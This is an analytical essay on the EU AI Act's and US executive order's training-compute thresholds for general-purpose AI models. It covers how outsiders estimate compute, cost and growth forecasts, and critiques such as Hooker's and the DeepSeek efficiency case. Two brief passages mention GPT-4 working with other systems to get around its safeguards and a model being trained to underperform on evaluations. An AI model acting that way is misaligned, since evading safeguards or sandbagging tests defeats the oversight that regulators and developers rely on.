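Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The compute threshold applies to the first condition. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses systemic risk.

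Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", given the state of the art when the Act came into force. It calls 10^25 an initial threshold but does not explain why that number was chosen. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which courts use to interpret it but which create no duties themselves.

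Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, which can be before training is complete. If the two weeks started only when the model crossed the threshold, a company with a large cluster could finish the run before the notice was due. The Commission can classify a model as having systemic risk even if its developer did not report it.

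When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands. Rebutting the presumption will be hard. As Technology's Legal Edge points out, safety measures don't help, because the developer has to show that the risk is absent, not just reduced. It may need to show that certain abilities haven't emerged and won't, and the Commission has wide discretion in judging which models are "the most advanced". The AI Act is still more accommodating on this point than the Digital Services Act, under which a platform that disputes its status has to go to court.

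For models below 10^25, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must take into account:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the compute used for training, or indirect signs of it such as cost, duration or energy use;
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
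- benchmarks and other tests of capability, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use;
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it;
- the number of registered end users.

Much of this list comes from ideas that were rejected as the main test. Spain's October paper had a tier for widely used systems, which the final Act reduced to two entries in an annex. The figure of 10,000 business users also appears in the Digital Markets Act, so the drafters seem to have reused a familiar number. Passing that figure doesn't automatically place a model in the systemic-risk class, whereas passing 10^25 does unless the developer successfully argues that the model doesn't belong there.

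A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a new assessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class. In the December draft, the AI Office designated models. In the version that ambassadors endorsed on 2 February 2024, reproduced in *Classification of general purpose AI models*, the Commission as a whole designated them. Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, this changed who signs the decision more than who prepares it.

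The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, by adopting a delegated act under Article 51. A delegated act is a binding measure that amends specific details of a law. It takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three. The Commission may change the figure, add other thresholds or add benchmarks. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as currently under review.

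### Which models the Commission wanted to cover

On 11 December 2023, three days after the deal, the Commission said the figure was aimed at the then-current generation of frontier models, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. The Commission added that negotiators hadn't discussed whether specific models such as GPT-4 would be covered.

Those two statements are hard to fully reconcile. To know that 10^25 would capture current frontier models, somebody must have compared it with compute estimates for those models, and only a few companies had such models. Perhaps officials made the comparison beforehand and the negotiators never raised it. The Commission also had a reason to play down the subject, since a threshold designed around GPT-4 would look like a rule aimed at one American company. Fortune (2023) reported that experts thought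 GPT-4 was the only model that met the threshold automatically.

The Commission has since explained the threshold more fully in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers. It says the threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far. It estimates that training one costs tens of millions of euros and notes that only a handful of companies develop them. The Commission argues that the most advanced models may bring new risks because they are pushing the state of the art, but it does not suggest that some dangerous ability appears at 10^25.

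The Act doesn't settle whether the threshold should rise or fall over time, a tension already present in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The aim of singling out the most advanced models is a reason to raise it, while better algorithms, which recital 111 also mentions, are a reason to lower it. The Commission adds that society may adapt to powerful models, which would reduce the risk they pose. The Commission has no formula for weighing these considerations.

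*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* calls the definitions tautological. High-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models, and systemic risks are risks specific to high-impact capabilities, so neither concept helps decide where the line should be. This makes the compute figure more important than the drafters may have intended, since it is the only part of the definition a developer can check with arithmetic.

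### Too high or too low?

Philipp Hacker, a German law professor who had proposed his own layered rules for foundation models, responded to the deal on 9 December. Hacker (2023) called the duties for the top class of models "fairly comprehensive and good" but thought the threshold was too high, because to his knowledge only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it.

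OpenAI's own safety report on GPT-4 gives this objection some support. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* finds that most of the risks in the report, including disinformation, privacy violations and help with weapons, had already appeared in smaller models. The main new one was that GPT-4 could work with other systems to get around its safeguards. A threshold that only GPT-4 crosses is an odd choice for a law that aims to reduce the risks in the report. The Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most capable models, but that definition meets the objection only by excluding the other risks.

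Supporters of tiers had also argued that strict rules for a few companies would help smaller ones. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, wrote that tiers would let competitors to the major AI companies emerge without onerous restrictions. Researchers and campaign groups had signed an open letter backing Spain's plan as a balanced approach, according to Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*. Anyone who accepts the argument about smaller companies has a reason to want a high threshold, even if they also want strict duties above it.

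Most industry groups objected to having any compute threshold. The European AI Forum argued that the number of operations used in training is unrelated to risk, that developers could easily get around the criterion, and that lawmakers would constantly have to update it. It wanted developers' duties to depend on openness instead. Developers who published their models and documented the risks would have no further duties, while those who kept their models closed would need outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards. That rule would have burdened companies such as OpenAI the most. The Forum also warned that extra requirements would raise costs and delay young companies' products.

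KI Bundesverband objected that a compute figure would soon be out of date because models were becoming smaller and needed less hardware. It thought criteria such as the number of business users would last longer, but complained that the Act was too vague about them.

Google, whose Gemini was one of the few models near the threshold, lobbied against every numerical criterion under discussion. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) describes two models trained with the same compute, which a FLOP threshold would treat identically even if only one had carefully checked data and continuous safety testing. Google also rejected the number of users as a criterion, since a model with few users could do great harm if those users made critical decisions. It preferred tests of what a model can do, which it compared to crash tests for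 cars.

Google concedes more in its paper than the Forum did in its own. It accepts that compute and capability are associated as long as the design, training method and data stay the same, and it admits that the tests it favours were not yet well established. DigitalEurope (2023) went further in a statement of 23 November, asserting that the concept of a high-impact model "cannot be measured". These admissions probably help to explain why compute survived the negotiations. Its critics wanted different replacements, and none had a finished test that could go into a law in December 2023.

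Stanford's researchers had the most developed alternative, which was to base the top tier on a model's demonstrated effect on society. The EU could measure this by counting paying customers, the products built on the model, or the questions users sent it. The researchers didn't propose a threshold for any of these measures, because developers disclosed too little about how people used their models, and recommended leaving that decision to the AI Office. The negotiators included an AI Office and user numbers in the Act but kept compute as the default. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) later noted this difference.

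Stanford's team was sceptical of the complaints about cost and asked companies to say which requirements were expensive. They judged that reporting compute would cost almost nothing because developers already tracked it. They couldn't estimate the cost of the upper tier's duties, but expected it to be small next to the cost of building such a model. European industry was divided. Mistral, a French developer, complained about the burden of the Act, while the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, wanted requirements for foundation models because its members build products on them.

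With the threshold at 10^25, the systemic-risk duties put little burden on European developers at first, because the models that experts placed above it were American. The worry was that European developers would cross it as their training compute grew. A company training at a tenth of the threshold in December 2023, and increasing its compute at the average rate of 4.4 times a year, would have crossed it in the summer of 2025, about when the duties took effect.

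A threshold low enough to satisfy critics like Hacker would have caused that problem sooner. To cover Falcon-180B, the EU would have needed a threshold below 3.8 × 10^24, and a run of that size costs less than $3 million at Heim and Koessler's price. Covering Llama 2 would have required one below 8.4 × 10^23, or about $600,000 of computing. Many European start-ups could afford that much computing, but not so easily the evaluations, incident reporting and security that the Act requires above the threshold.

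## Estimates of training compute and which models each number covered

Alstott told senators that 10^26 operations was several times the compute of any existing system, and the European Commission said it had intended 10^25 to cover the frontier models of the day. Both explanations can be checked against estimates of how much compute models of the time had used. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic didn't publish totals for their models, so the check is only as reliable as outsiders' estimation methods.

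### How outsiders work out a total

Epoch AI has compiled a list of models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. The detailed version dates from mid-2025 and contains 33 models. To find them, Epoch checked recent releases from companies with enough chips for such a run, the top of the main benchmark rankings, and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

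Where a developer has disclosed enough, Epoch uses one of the two standard formulas, multiplying chips by time or parameters by data. Its estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 operations, is based on the hardware and the length of the training run. That figure is plausible. A 100-day run at 40% utilisation would have required about 19,500 A100s, nearly five times as many as the Falcon team used.

Cost is sometimes the best evidence of how much compute a model's training used. Epoch divided the known cost of training Mistral Large by a cloud company's rental price to get chip time, and from that estimated about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so Epoch estimated a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, which covers nearly the whole distance between the two legal thresholds.

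When Epoch has even less information about a model, it infers training compute from benchmark scores. Its researchers collect results for models whose compute is known and fit a curve for each benchmark that relates score to compute. They use each curve to estimate the compute that corresponds to the model's score, then take the median across benchmarks. They tested the method by hiding the known compute of some models and trying to recover it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

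An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. This happened at 10^25 in two of the seven results Epoch lists from this check. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, and a Llama 3 model that took 6.3 × 10^24 was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25. Five of the seven results were overestimates, including these two. Seven is a small sample, but there is a reason to expect this bias. Newer models perform better for the same amount of compute, so a curve fitted to older models will overestimate their compute. Epoch gives this as its reason for not applying the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro.

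Epoch AI labels only nine of the 33 estimates "high-precision". It includes eight models without a number because they outperform earlier models and their developers have plenty of hardware. It also names 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but can't confidently rule out. When Epoch began tracking models above 10^23 operations, partly in response to the two laws, it identified 81 and found another 86 that might qualify but had no confirmed training details.

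### The largest models of late 2023

The table lists well-known large models announced by the time EU negotiators reached their deal, in order of announcement. The totals for Llama 2 and Falcon-180B come from the developers' own data, and the rest from Epoch AI.

| Model | Announced in 2023 | Training compute (operations) | Basis of the estimate | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and duration | Between the thresholds |
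| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | July | Unknown | None | Unknown |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | July | 8.4 × 10^23 | Parameters and data | Below both |
| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | September | 3.8 × 10^24 | Parameters and data | Below both |
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | November | 2.2 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Between the thresholds |
| Inflection-2 (Inflection) | November | 1.0 × 10^25 | Developer's own figure | On the EU threshold |
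| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December | 5.0 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores and hardware | Between the thresholds |

When Biden signed the order on 30 October, GPT-4 was the largest model on this list. The order's threshold was 4.8 times Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, which fits Alstott's "several times larger" well. Epoch's estimate would have to be too low by a factor of nearly five for GPT-4 to have reached 10^26.

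Claude 2 is the main gap in the estimates. Anthropic published no training-compute total for it, and it isn't among Epoch's 33 models. Epoch estimates that its successor, Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, took 1.6 × 10^25 operations. If Claude 2 took less, as one would expect, its total was well below 10^26 but could have been above or below 10^25.

Epoch made these estimates after the fact, so they can't show what officials believed in 2023. But Alstott's phrase implied that the largest model had used about as much compute as Epoch estimated, so people close to the drafting were apparently working from similar figures.

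When the EU reached its agreement on 8 December, three models on the list were above 10^25 and one was at the threshold. The next day, Hacker made a good guess about which models exceeded it. Google announced Gemini on 6 December, the day the last trilogue began, so the negotiators had almost no time to consider outside estimates of it. GPT-4 is therefore the more likely reference point. Inflection reported that Inflection-2 used about 10^25 operations. The Act covers models that used more than 10^25, so whether it covers Inflection-2 depends on digits that the company rounded away.

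It is less certain that GPT-4's training compute was above 10^25 than that it was below 10^26, because an estimate just over twice too high would put the true figure under 10^25. The gap between the largest models and the American threshold of 10^26 was also shrinking. Gemini Ultra's estimated total was half of 10^26, and it was based partly on benchmark scores, which typically give estimates that are off by a factor of about two. It's possible, though not likely, that Google had already crossed the American threshold less than six weeks after the signing.

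Still, given these estimates, anyone who wanted a round power of ten had few alternatives. For the US, 10^27 would have been almost 50 times GPT-4's estimated compute, too much to describe as "several times". For the EU, 10^24 would have covered openly available models such as Falcon-180B. A figure such as 5 × 10^25 would also have been above every known model in October, and only the preference for powers of ten rules it out.

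### What each number cost

In March 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worked out what a developer would have to spend to reach each threshold. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed Nvidia H100 chips working on 8-bit numbers, with a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, 40% utilisation and a bulk price of $2 per chip-hour:

10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) = 34.7 million chip-hours

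34.7 million × $2 = $69 million

Clark multiplied the result by 1.5 to allow for bugs and hardware failures. That gave a cost of about $104 million for 10^26 operations and $10.4 million for 10^25.

The estimated cost of 10^26 operations depends heavily on the assumptions, ranging from about $100 million to $200 million at 2024 prices. Clark also priced the computation on the older A100, which can't use that 8-bit format, and got $119 million before any allowance for failures, or nearly $180 million with it. On H100s working in 16-bit numbers, the cost would double to about $210 million. Heim and Koessler's later figure of $70 million equals Clark's 8-bit H100 estimate before the allowance, so the two sources differ less than they seem to.

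The Commission's estimate of "tens of millions of euros" for the EU threshold is higher than Clark's, probably because of older chips and a broader definition of training cost. Estimates also differ for the US order's lower threshold for biological models. Epoch AI put the cost of models above 10^23 operations at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, several times what Heim and Koessler's rate implies.

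The American drafters could have started from a price of $100 million and converted it into operations. CNAS and *Frontier AI Regulation* both gave roughly that price in July 2023, so officials may well have found it attractive. But a price is a poor basis for a particular number of operations, because a change of chip or number format can double the number a given sum buys. The phrase "a $100 million model" is also ambiguous. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for CNAS, put the final training run of a frontier model at tens of millions of dollars and the full cost, with earlier runs and experiments, at around $100 million. By full cost, GPT-4's generation had already reached $100 million, so a threshold at that price meant to exclude it would have failed.

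Clark expected the EU to regulate far more companies and systems than its negotiators had anticipated, because very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run but many had spent over $10 million. He guessed that Mistral was among the latter.

### How long a fixed number would last

Scharre's report appeared the same month and examined, among other things, how better hardware and algorithms would affect the order's threshold over time. It projects the figures above forward but isn't an independent check on them, because it draws on Epoch's data and several people who had shaped the debate, including Heim and Anderljung, commented on drafts.

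Scharre reported that the compute used for the largest models was doubling about every seven months. Gemini Ultra fits that trend almost exactly, since nine months of growth from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 gives 5.1 × 10^25. On the same trend, a developer would have released the first model above 10^26 about sixteen months after GPT-4, in July 2024. A model would therefore have passed the "several times larger" threshold only nine months after the order.

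The report projected that the largest runs would use about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 by the late 2020s or early 2030s, even allowing for limits on money and hardware. That would be about 2 × 10^28 operations, or 200 times the order's threshold. The order was written for models that didn't yet exist, but by then it would also cover models far behind the frontier.

Meanwhile, reaching the threshold would become cheaper. Scharre found that the cost of the largest runs was doubling every ten months, more slowly than their compute. At those rates, the price of a fixed number of operations falls about sixfold in five years, so Clark's $104 million for 10^26 would become about $17 million by 2029. Epoch later estimated a slower improvement, with chips delivering 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year, which gives $28 million. In either case, a well-funded start-up could afford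 to reach the threshold before the end of the decade, when only the richest companies could in 2023.

Better algorithms lower costs much faster. Scharre estimated that the cost of training a model to any given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years, which raises the question of whether the number of operations remains a good guide to risk.

### The count since 2023

Clark's prediction about Europe held up well. The 33 models on Epoch's mid-2025 list came from about a dozen developers, including ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei in China, Aramco in Saudi Arabia, and Mistral. The Commission had said that only a handful of companies developed such models. The dozen may not all sell in the EU, but the group had grown quickly. Mistral Large, released less than three months after the political agreement, probably crossed the threshold narrowly, and Epoch puts its successor at 2.1 ×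 10^25, so a European developer had reached the top tier long before the duties applied.

Epoch's count is also narrower than a regulator's might be. It excludes unannounced models and treats all models built on one training run as one. Under the EU's guidelines, a modified model counts as new if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Only two of the 33 models had estimates above the American threshold of 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch marked as speculative. Grok-3, the first in Epoch's data to pass the threshold, came out in February 2025, seven months later than Scharre's growth rate implies and four weeks after Trump revoked the order. If Epoch's estimates are right, nobody released a general-purpose model above 10^26 during the fifteen months the order was in force. The order may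 still have had some effect, because it covered planned training as well as finished models, and xAI must have begun work on Grok-3 while it still applied.

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* forecast how quickly the number of models above the thresholds would change. It projected the size of each year's largest training run from how much companies would invest, how much computing a dollar would buy, and how long runs would last. It assumed that smaller runs would be spread out below the largest in roughly the same pattern as since 2010, then sampled from that pattern to count the models above each threshold.

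| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

Epoch tested the approach by using its own data up to 2022 to forecast the number of new models in 2024. Across four thresholds, the forecasts were off by five models on average, which is a small error for a forecast in the hundreds but a large one for a forecast of ten. In an informal forecast in July 2024, Epoch's staff gave an average 90th-percentile guess of 25 models above 10^26 by 2026.

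The median forecast now looks too high, although the evidence is incomplete. It assumed that the largest run would grow 4.6-fold a year, which would have taken Grok-3's total to about 4.5 × 10^27 in eighteen months. But in a summary of its findings from 2026, Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26, barely more than Grok-3. Scharre's slower growth rate also looks too high, as it implies about 1.8 × 10^27 by December 2026. Epoch still reports average growth of about fivefold a year since 2020. Either growth has slowed recently or the largest runs are no longer public, which is possible because companies disclose less than they did.

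### How much compute do the leading models of 2026 use?

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. He said that these included some models that had advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

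According to backslashN, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified on Twitter that the compute figure in Kaplan's article includes the training stages after pretraining. The article leaves room for doubt because most of it concerns pretraining loss, which those stages don't affect. The distinction matters because developers now use far more compute after pretraining than they did in 2023.

Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, had given a very different impression when he objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he said the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models, but gives no source for 10^27.

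The two statements could both be true, because Kaplan said "most" and Sacks said "leading". Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on LessWrong, pointed out in a reply to backslashN that under Kaplan's wording, Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26. Nesov's illustrative figure for Fable 5.0 is 3 × 10^26, less than a third of Sacks's number. Nesov expects the model whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 to use about 1.5 × 10^27. If those guesses are right, 10^27 is closer to the training compute of Anthropic's next generation of models than to that of its current one.

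Nesov also revised his estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series. He had first put it at 3 × 10^26 operations, assuming that Anthropic trained in 8-bit numbers. After Kaplan's disclosure he thought it more likely that Anthropic had used 16-bit numbers and about half as many chips. Each change halves the number of operations, so together they cut the estimate to about 7.5 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold. Epoch's speculative 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 may be too high for similar reasons. If so, only one model on its mid-2025 list was above 10^26.

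Anthropic has the money and machines for a bigger run. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. At Clark's 2024 price, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about 1% of that quarter's spending. The largest known AI data centre, which Anthropic uses with Amazon, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 10^26 operations in just over four days and 10^27 in six weeks. A company's total compute also has to cover experiments and running finished models for customers, so it is a poor guide to the size of any one training run. Someone who reasoned from the size of the data centres could easily believe Sacks's figure.

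Kaplan is the better source on Claude because he can see the company's records. He says most Claude models stayed below 10^26, while Grok 4's estimated total is five times that. Nobody at OpenAI, Google or xAI has published a comparable statement about their 2026 models. Leading models in late 2026 probably range from somewhat under 10^26 to several times that, and undisclosed runs could have reached 10^27.

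In October 2023, the American threshold of 10^26 was above the training compute of every known model, as Alstott wanted. By late 2026, some of the most capable models are above it and some are below, as was true of 10^25 when the EU adopted it.

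## Whether training compute is a good enough indicator of risk

Some of the most capable models of 2026 used more than 10^26 operations in training and others used less, which raises the question of how closely the threshold is related to danger. Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the two have little to do with each other. At the time, Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the research laboratory of the model developer Cohere, and had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation* a year earlier.

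### Hooker's objection

Hooker's essay argues that governments published no reason for choosing 10^26 or 10^25 over a larger or smaller number, and that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for any fixed number to stay correct.

Researchers had already found that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but these effects appear far below 10^25, so the thresholds must be aimed at future dangers. Hooker wanted governments to say which dangers they meant. Scaling laws don't justify the thresholds, because they predict a model's loss, while legislators need to know how much compute will produce a particular dangerous ability. Researchers have predicted some abilities well, such as writing code, but others improve erratically, and many of the curves used for these predictions are fitted to fewer than 100 models.

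Hooker also showed how fast small models were improving. On a public ranking of openly available AI models, the average score of the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon-180B.

These comparisons use the number of parameters, but the laws count training compute. The Falcon example still holds when measured in compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, less than a fifth of Falcon's total. Hooker's other example, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, is weaker. BLOOM had 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but took fewer operations to train, about 4 × 10^23.

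Critics are partly right that the numbers are arbitrary. Both were based on the state of the industry, since 10^26 was several times the largest existing run and 10^25 was meant to cover the frontier models of the day, but nobody has shown that risk changes at either number. That alone doesn't rule out using them, because a driver just over the legal alcohol limit is also hardly more dangerous than one just under it. Hooker accepts such fixed limits where the thing being measured is stable. Alcohol affects drivers much as it did ten years ago, but the ability of a model trained with a given amount of compute has changed enormously.

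### Heim and Koessler's reply

In their 2024 paper responding to Hooker, Heim and Koessler conceded that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, and the errors build up along the chain. If each correlation were 0.8 and the errors were independent, compute and risk would have a correlation of only about 0.5.

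Defenders of the training-compute threshold support it as a first filter. Regulators would use it to choose which models to examine, while each developer's obligations would depend on tests and risk assessments. Developers could later drop precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before it begins a fuller study.

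Training compute is a useful indicator of risk because developers can estimate it before training and would find it hard to understate. A developer can train a model to do badly on a test without making it less capable, but using less compute with the same method produces a weaker model. Cloud providers can also check how much compute a customer used without seeing its data or model design.

A developer could stop training just below the threshold. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at the firm Cravath, worry that this would leave models more error-prone than necessary. They accept that the law needs a clear line but doubt that compute is the right measure.

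The reply that compute is only a first filter answers only part of Hooker's objection. If the filter selects a harmless model, later tests correct the mistake, though they take some time and money. If it misses a dangerous one, there are no later tests. The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission classify a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, but the American order had no such procedure for individual models. The case for a compute threshold therefore depends mostly on how many dangerous models fall below it.

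### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, separate three kinds of limit that people often run together.

| Threshold | What it measures | Example | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | 10^25 operations | First filter for scrutiny and basic precautions |
| Capability | What a model can do | Ability to give instructions for obtaining a biological weapon | Main trigger for stronger safeguards |
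| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | In US aviation, a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that prevents safe flight | Guide to setting capability thresholds |

A risk threshold is ideal in principle because it concerns harm directly. Aviation regulators can use one because they have long experience of how aircraft fail, but there is little historical data for AI, and a general-purpose model can cause harm in too many ways to list them all. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds for now. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written such thresholds into their safety policies by 2024.

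Under this scheme, a compute threshold shouldn't decide whether a company may train or release a model. A legal cap on the number of operations used in training would break that rule. The American duty to report fits it, as do the EU's duties to evaluate models and report incidents. The EU's duties to reduce risks and protect models from theft go further, and Heim and Koessler want the codes of practice to vary those duties according to test results.

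### What 10^26 operations buy after two years

Better algorithms make a fixed threshold more permissive each year, and Scharre's figures give a way to estimate how quickly. Of the thousandfold fall in five years in the cost of reaching a given level of ability, cheaper computing accounts for roughly sixfold, which leaves about 170-fold for better algorithms, or 2.8-fold a year. Two years after the executive order, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023 would be:

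10^26 ÷ 2.8² ≈ 1.3 × 10^25

By October 2025, a developer could train below the American threshold and get a model that would have taken nearly eight times the threshold to train in 2023. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate at which training becomes more efficient.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed in October 2025 | Compute needed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
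| 2.8-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

These calculations assume that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, which is often wrong. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, of a technique that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by 4 in a run of 10^25. A rate of efficiency improvement measured on small models may therefore be too low for the largest ones, and a rate measured on the largest models may overstate how much compute a small developer can save.

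Nesov made a more recent guess in the reply to backslashN, suggesting that with methods that became available in 2026, a training run performs like one with about three times the compute. On Nesov's figures, Anthropic's Fable 5.0 may have needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and a model equal to it would now need about 10^26.

Heim and Koessler point out that the threshold would need to fall at most as fast as efficiency improves, and perhaps more slowly, because society may also become better at handling models of a given ability.

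### Compute used after pretraining

Reinforcement learning is now a major part of training. The developer gives a pretrained model problems to solve, scores its attempts, and adjusts the parameters so that successful approaches become more likely. When Heim and Koessler advised counting only pretraining compute, they didn't expect later stages to improve a model as much as several generations of scaling would.

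Evidence from Kaplan now weighs against that advice. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan compared models' pretraining loss with their scores on a general index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss of 0.876 but scored 137, while o3, with a loss of 0.902, scored 149. The o-series models had undergone extensive reinforcement learning. The link between loss and capability, the middle one in Heim and Koessler's chain, is therefore much weaker than it looked when they wrote.

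Lawmakers can deal with some of this by counting all the training compute, as the EU does. But that total leaves out the compute a model uses when it answers a question. Models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, or produce many answers and have a program pick the best. Hooker cites an estimate that techniques applied after training improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^25 operations would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26.

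Heim and Koessler cite the same estimate but draw a milder conclusion. They suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future techniques, which would cover much of that range but not all of it. They also cite evidence that some of these techniques help larger models more, so the models with the most training compute might stay ahead. That is plausible if every developer uses the same techniques, but less so if one has found a better one.

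### DeepSeek and distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". The student can come close to the teacher's ability with far less compute. The EU's guidelines count the operations used to generate private synthetic data, but these are few. A teacher that uses 200 billion parameters per token would perform about 4 × 10^23 operations to write a trillion tokens, or 4% of the EU threshold. The student's developer avoids the much larger amount of compute needed to train the teacher.

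The models of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, combine all these effects. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of them, in this case about 37 billion, for each token:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24

That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Hooker complains that the laws don't explain how to count such models. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula gives 6.0 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold. But the laws refer to operations used in training, so the lower figure is the natural reading. DeepSeek's reported chip time, 2.8 million hours on a version of the H100 made for China, also points to a total below 10^25. At 40% utilisation, it gives 4.0 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit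 numbers or 7.9 × 10^24 in 8-bit numbers.

V3 took less than a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which had come out 21 months earlier. If the two models were equally capable, training efficiency would have improved about 2.9-fold a year, close to the rate from Scharre's figures. DeepSeek's own tests put V3 roughly level with GPT-4o, a stronger model than the original GPT-4, so the gain was probably larger. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, so some of the gain may have come from distillation.

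That month DeepSeek released R1, made by applying reinforcement learning to V3, and reported that it matched o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek later put the cost of this extra training at $294,000. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 2 × 10^23 operations, so including it would raise the training total only from 3.3 to 3.5 × 10^24. DeepSeek also used about 800,000 examples written by R1 and other models to retrain much smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, and reported that the better ones roughly matched OpenAI's o1-mini.

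A defender of thresholds can say that DeepSeek was catching up with the leaders. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the best language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first. On this view, regulators could have learned what R1 might do by examining o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. But this early warning is useful only if regulators can act on it, and DeepSeek published R1's parameters, so anyone could run it without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its own service. It is also harder to argue that the best models have consistently used the most compute since Anthropic disclosed that some Claude models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 operations.

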